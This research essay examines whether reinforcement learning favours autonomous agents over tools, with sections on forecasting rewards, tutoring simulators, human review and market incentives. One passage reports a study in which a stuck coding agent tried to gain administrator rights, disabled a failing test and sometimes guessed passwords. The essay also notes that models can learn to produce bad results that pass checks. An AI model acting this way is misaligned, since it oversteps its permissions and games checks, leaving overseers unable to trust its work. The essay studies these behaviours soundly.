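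Even this simulator may learn from guidance more easily than real players do. After receiving a tutor's guidance on a mistake, it found the correct move 91% of the time. Yang and colleagues treat a high figure as a strength, because a simulator that doesn't respond to guidance can't be used to train a tutor. But they compared its new move with the engine's choice, not with what the real player would have done after the same explanation. A player who has just blundered may well need more than one hint. The study also didn't measure whether anyone played better after using the tutor.

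The tutoring and collaboration experiments show that RL can train a model to guide someone or ask useful questions instead of finishing the task itself. It is less certain how much real people benefit, and the benefit seems to depend heavily on who or what stood in for them during training.

### Forecasts for someone else's decision

The weather model GraphCast learned without RL, but researchers have since used RL to train language models to forecast political and economic events, with a reward based on the Brier score. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores

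$$(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09 \;\text{ if the event happens,} \qquad (0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49 \;\text{ if it does not.}$$

Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening. The forecast's average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An exaggerated forecast of 90% would average 0.25, as would a forecast of 50%. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting the probability they believe. A reward for correct yes-or-no predictions would treat all forecasts above 50% the same.

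*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative of the Brier score as the reward. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the gains from this and related work at 5–10%, and warns that long training can push a model toward forecasts near 0% or 100%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to questions in general. The model gives an answer and its confidence, and earns 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. At 70% confidence, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one −0.49. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made models' confidence less accurate, while this reward made it more accurate.

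In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) applied the same reward to forecasting. They turned news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by a certain date. With this reward, their model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown". They therefore counted correctness twice, which raised the average for such a guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

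They tested the final model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 302 questions about events after its training period. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model 15 times its size. Its confidence also became better calibrated on science and general-knowledge questions unrelated to forecasting.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared several reward formulas on 965 new questions, and every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model. *FutureWorld* trained a model on live questions as their answers came in, and the model's forecasts improved over eight days of training. The model worked like an agent during its research, deciding what to search for before making a forecast, but its output was a probability that a person could use or ignore.

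But a single outcome is a noisy reward. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance still gets the bad score of 0.49 three times in ten. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that such rewards can reinforce a lucky guess and penalize a well-supported forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) got better results by training models to match prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Those prices are less noisy than single outcomes, but a model trained to match them will also learn the market's mistakes.

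None of these experiments tested whether anyone made better decisions. Better forecasts sometimes make no difference. If a couple will move their wedding indoors only when the chance of rain is above 60%, they will make the same choice with a forecast of 10% as with one of 30%, although the two can have very different Brier scores. In other cases, the forecast that a person needs can't be scored. A minister choosing between two pension reforms wants to know what each would do, but only one will become law, so nobody will find out whether the forecast for the other was right. Even for the reform that passes, the most important effects may take decades to appear.

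## What in reinforcement learning still favors agents

Developers can use reinforcement learning (RL) to train forecasters, tutors and writing partners as well as autonomous agents, but agents may still have advantages. Involving people slows down training, and rewarding a model for finished work may teach it not to ask for help. After training, an automatic check can replace a human reviewer. Companies may also be more willing to pay for agents, whatever the training method.

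### People slow down training

Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and wants the model to attempt each one 16 times, for a total of 160,000 rollouts. A checker that takes 2 seconds per rollout and can score 1,000 at a time needs a little over 5 minutes for all of them. If each rollout instead takes 5 minutes of a person's time, the total is about 13,300 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

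Hiring a thousand people would cut this to about 13 hours, but training would still pause each round until the scores came in. Even with one person for every rollout, a 5-minute pause at each of the 10,400 steps in DeepSeek's experiment would have added up to 36 days. With a 2-second checker, the total would have been less than 6 hours.

People are also hard to reset. To compare 16 ways of explaining fractions, a developer needs 16 attempts from the same starting point, but a pupil who has heard one explanation starts the next one knowing more. Using 16 different pupils adds noise, because some learn faster than others. Lessons also take time. A program can mark a pupil's test in a second, but the lesson before it still takes an hour. Karpathy's conditions that practice be "resettable" and "efficient" therefore favor training without people, even when the results are easy to score.

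This advantage extends beyond checkable tasks. A model can keep writing policy memos for an AI judge to score without waiting for a person, although the scores may be unreliable.

Developers have several ways to avoid the delay. They can train with simulated users, which are fast and easy to reset, but training with unrealistic ones may not help real people. They can also use records of how people used earlier versions of a system, as *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) proposes. Brown, who leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which makes RL tools, points out that later events in a record can reveal where a system went wrong, even if nobody could have written a scoring rule in advance. AI models can analyze these records at length, and developers can then turn the conclusions into short questions for scoring new attempts.

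In another of Brown's techniques, a developer takes a completed change to a program, removes the new code but keeps its tests, and asks the model to restore the deleted code. The developer knows that a solution exists because someone has already written one.

Companies already train on data from users. SemiAnalysis reports that such data lets Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, train competitive models without the resources of a leading AI company. But a record of use only shows how someone responded to what the system did. If an adviser recommended iron supplements and the user took them, the record doesn't show what would have happened if the adviser had first asked about the user's diet. Examples of finished work known to be good are also easier to find for code than for career advice.

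Developers can also train a model by itself and let people direct it later, as Xin and colleagues did with their step suggester for Lean. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, give a reason to doubt that this always works. They distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useful only to someone with the right expertise. They argue that an automation tool that fails at its task also makes a bad collaboration tool.

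Their main example is CheXpert, a program that reads medical scans. It did better than two-thirds of the radiologists in one study, yet on average the radiologists performed no better with its help. They frequently overrode it when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. But in another study, of 2,133 medical cases, doctors who reviewed suggestions from AI models were right in about 85% more cases than doctors working alone, and in 15 to 20% more than an AI model alone. Neither study compared a model trained alone with one trained to work with doctors, so they don't show how much the training mattered.

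### When a program can accept the result

A program that scores attempts during training can also accept or reject results after training. If a coding agent's work passes the tests, its user has less reason to read the code. Branwen and the founders of Mechanize argue that people slow down increasingly fast machines. An automatic check makes it less risky to take people out of the process.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how a firm might make this choice. In their model, work consists of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step, or AI can do it and a person reviews the result. The firm can also give AI several consecutive steps, called an AI chain, and have a person review only the result of the last one. For example, AI might fetch data, analyze it and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report.

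Let $q_i$ be the probability that AI gets step $i$ right, and let $t_r$ be the time a person needs to request and check the result of the last step, $r$. A chain that starts at step $\ell$ then takes, on average,

$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \cdots \times q_r}$$

of the person's time. The denominator is the chance that every step succeeds. If any step fails, the AI has to try the whole chain again.

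To see how this works, suppose there are three steps that would each take a person 15 minutes. Requesting and checking an AI result takes 10 minutes, except in the last column, where a new automatic test cuts this to 1 minute for the final step. These invented numbers give the following average times for a person:

| Who does the work | AI is right 90% of the time per step | AI is right 50% of the time per step | AI is right 50% of the time, with a quick final check |
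|---|---|---|---|
| A person does every step | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| AI does every step and a person checks each one | 33 minutes | 60 minutes | 42 minutes |
| AI does every step and a person checks only the last | 14 minutes | 80 minutes | 8 minutes |

If checks are slow, the chain is the best choice for reliable AI and the worst for unreliable AI. If the final check is quick, the chain is the best choice even for unreliable AI, because although it fails seven times out of eight, each failure takes only a minute of the person's time.

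The formula therefore implies that making the finished work cheaper to check favors longer stretches without human review. Cheaper checking doesn't always have this effect. If only the first two steps became quick to check, the firm would do best to give those to AI and have the person write the report. If every check became cheaper by the same proportion, AI would take over more steps from people, but the choice between chaining AI steps and reviewing each one wouldn't change.

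The formula also assumes that the final check never accepts a bad result. Suppose it accepts all good results and 2% of bad ones. For the reliable AI in the table, whose chain succeeds 73% of the time, less than 1% of accepted results would be bad. For the unreliable AI, about 12% would be. An easy check therefore has to be very accurate to make unreliable AI worth using. If the same check also provided the reward during training, the problem could be worse, because the model might have learned to produce bad results that pass.

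Demirer and colleagues also looked for chains in real work. They combined descriptions of American occupations with data on how people used Anthropic's Claude, and used a GPT model to order each occupation's tasks. Tasks done with AI tended to come one after another. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after it. But the average run was only 1.45 tasks long, and the data don't show whether easier checking produced the longer runs.

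In their model, a person always checks the end of the chain. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) instead models a worker who can do a task themselves, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Small changes in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly between these options. Human review could therefore last through years of gradual progress and then disappear quickly.

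A reliable check also weakens one of Autor and Manyika's arguments for collaboration. They write that automation is much harder than collaboration because an automation tool has to work almost flawlessly, while a collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, only has to help. This is true of an elevator, but a theorem prover can fail a thousand times harmlessly if the proof checker Lean rejects the failures. In August 2025, Autor and Manyika thought AI probably wouldn't be ready for full automation for most of the next decade, but agents have already beaten that forecast in proving theorems.

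*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that people will stay involved even where only they can check the results. In its model, the cost of automating work keeps falling, but checking the work still takes scarce human time and experience. Firms can then profit from using agents whose work nobody has checked, while other people bear part of the risk. If the model is right, agents will also spread through hard-to-check work, and their popularity there won't be evidence that they do it well.

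Catalini and colleagues also observe that the first widely used AI products were for things people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. These products were mostly tools that people directed, so work that is easy for a person to check can suit tools very well, and the advantage for agents comes from checks that don't need a person.

### Rewards for finishing and asking for help

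Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if its finished work passes a test and 0 otherwise. If it is stuck and has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding by continuing, its average reward is 0.001 if it continues and 0 if it stops to report the problem. The reward therefore favors continuing unless there is a penalty for wasted time. Asking a question also brings no reward if nobody in the training environment can answer it.

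This teaches a model to keep going when it is stuck, which can be useful, but it doesn't teach it to take unnecessary steps. Seed-Prover 1.5 made fewer tool calls per proof as it improved.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents do when they can't finish a task. They added obstacles to 102 solvable programming tasks, and some of these obstacles could be removed only with outside help. In one run, an agent had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. Within five steps it had enough evidence that it lacked permission, but it kept retrying. It also tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

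When an obstacle required outside help, the eight models found enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps allowed. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, reduced that share to 6.7%. The share of runs in which an agent tried something unsafe after it had the evidence, such as guessing a password, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

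Chen and colleagues attribute this persistence to training for completion, but they didn't compare models with different training. The habit may be fairly easy to change, since a tool and some instructions removed much of it without retraining. It also varied between models. The two GPT-5.6 models never ran out of steps, even without the new tool. The smaller of two Qwen3-Coder models also rarely ran out, but it usually submitted its work as unverified and asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs where it needed to.

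The new tool had a small drawback. In ten runs with a temporary fault, agents handed over the task unsolved, although the fault would have cleared after two failed attempts.

Agents also need to ask when their instructions are incomplete, and missing information can be harder to notice than a locked folder. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each task deliberately left out several details, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions.

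Given three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. The three other models, from OpenAI and Google, solved even fewer tasks when they had to ask. Newer models may do better.

Trinh and colleagues then used RL to train a smaller open model to ask better questions. A question about a real gap added 0.3 points to the reward, and an irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end, the share of gaps the model had found was also added to the reward. The model solved more tasks after this training, although the reward didn't include solving them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

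The experiment is good evidence that RL can train a model to ask for help and that a program can score the questions. It doesn't show that rewarding only finished work would have failed. The tasks were practically impossible without the missing information, so rewarding only solutions would also have encouraged the model to ask. The most important factor may be whether the training environment includes someone who can answer.

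Developers also have to decide how much a question should cost. *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that work with people, gives a simple rule. The robot earns 1 for correctly acting without a question and −1 for wrongly doing so. If $c$ is the cost of a question, a necessary one earns $1 - c$ and an unnecessary one earns $-c$. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot doesn't need to ask. The average rewards are then

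$$\text{not asking: } 2p - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{asking: } (1-p) - c$$

and asking is better whenever $p < (2-c)/3$. If $c$ is 0.2, the robot should ask when it is less than 60% sure that it can manage alone. If $c$ is 0.8, it should ask only below 40%. By choosing $c$, the developer largely chooses how autonomous the robot will be.

In these experiments, the agents mostly needed permission, a missing fact or a clearer instruction. It is harder to reward an agent for knowing which decisions a person would want to make. An agent drafting a pension reform could fill every gap in its data and still decide for itself how to divide the costs between generations. To train it to leave that decision to the minister, developers would need examples of which decisions ministers want to make themselves, and ministers may disagree about that.

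### What companies pay for

Even if developers can train models to consult people, they may not have much reason to. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that demand for training environments was highest for coding. It believed that buyers were acquiring failed startups just for their private code, which they could turn into more training tasks. Other suppliers built copies of websites for agents to practice on, at about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, as Barber and Denain note in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

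Not all of this spending favors agents over tools. AI companies also hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write tasks and scoring guides, which can also be used to train models that advise people. In some environments, the model receives a request for a change halfway through a job, so it practices taking direction. SemiAnalysis itself expected AI to assist experts more than replace them in the near term.

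Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that markets invest too little in technology that makes human expertise more valuable. An AI system can keep a person involved without doing this. They imagine one system that guides an untrained worker through aircraft maintenance, and another that suggests tests and procedures to an experienced mechanic. Both systems need someone to do the physical work, but only the second makes the mechanic's expertise more valuable.

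One reason Acemoglu and colleagues give for the lack of investment is that managers may want to reduce the bargaining power of skilled workers. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year, of which $40 million goes to workers whose knowledge it can't easily replace. If automation lowers total earnings to $90 million but cuts the workers' share to $20 million, the owners get $70 million instead of $60 million. The researchers cite evidence that firms do target automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

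The companies that build AI have their own reasons to favor automation. The largest already know how to sell automation software, and startups that hope to sell to them have to fit their plans. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology in computer science in which the field's highest goal is to build machines that can outperform people at everything.

They describe their evidence about where AI investment goes as anecdotal. They accept that the kind of technology they want might be less profitable or not yet feasible, but doubt that this is the whole explanation. Their examples suggest that the same technology can serve different purposes. They compare an assistant for cleaners with the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers, and guess that the two are technically similar. The assistant's makers designed it to support workers' autonomy, while Amazon's app appears to be designed for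 monitoring and control.

### Separating RL, checking and the market

| Advantage for agents | Main cause | Evidence that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training goes faster without people | RL itself | Train copies of a model with real people, simulated people or nobody, on equal budgets, and test them all with real users |
| A program can accept finished work | Cheap checking | Give randomly chosen teams an automatic check for an agent they already use, and record how often they still review its work |
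| Rewards for finishing may discourage questions | RL, depending on the reward and environment | Train copies of a model with and without someone to ask, and compare how often they ask when they need to |
| Companies prefer to pay for agents | The market | Compare investment in tasks that are equally easy to check but differ in commercial value |

A check that is easy to run would favor agents even without RL. Heule and colleagues, for example, could leave their solver to search alone because a separate program checked its proof. By contrast, involving people slows training because RL needs so many attempts. That delay would shrink if models learned as much from a hundred attempts as they now do from a hundred thousand.

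Researchers could test whether rewards for finishing discourage questions by training four copies of one model on tasks with missing information. Two copies would have someone to ask and two wouldn't. In each pair, one would be rewarded only for finished work, and the other would also be rewarded for recognizing when it needed help. If the copy rewarded only for finished work learned to ask when someone was available, developers would mainly need to add people, or good simulations of them, to their training environments. If it didn't, they would also need to reward good questions. Researchers should also test the original model, since it may have been reluctant to ask before RL.

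The market's influence is the hardest to isolate, since companies invest in coding partly for how easy it is to check. Comparing code with formal mathematics would help, because proofs are at least as easy to check and have far fewer paying customers. But AI companies also pursue famous theorems for prestige, so routine proofs would make a better comparison.

Public funding could provide another test. Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to encourage AI that supports workers in health care and education. If a government paid for good environments for training such tools, and the tools soon improved as quickly as coding agents, then the main obstacle had probably been a lack of investment. If the tools still fell behind, a more likely explanation would be that their help is hard to score, or that training with people is hard in general.
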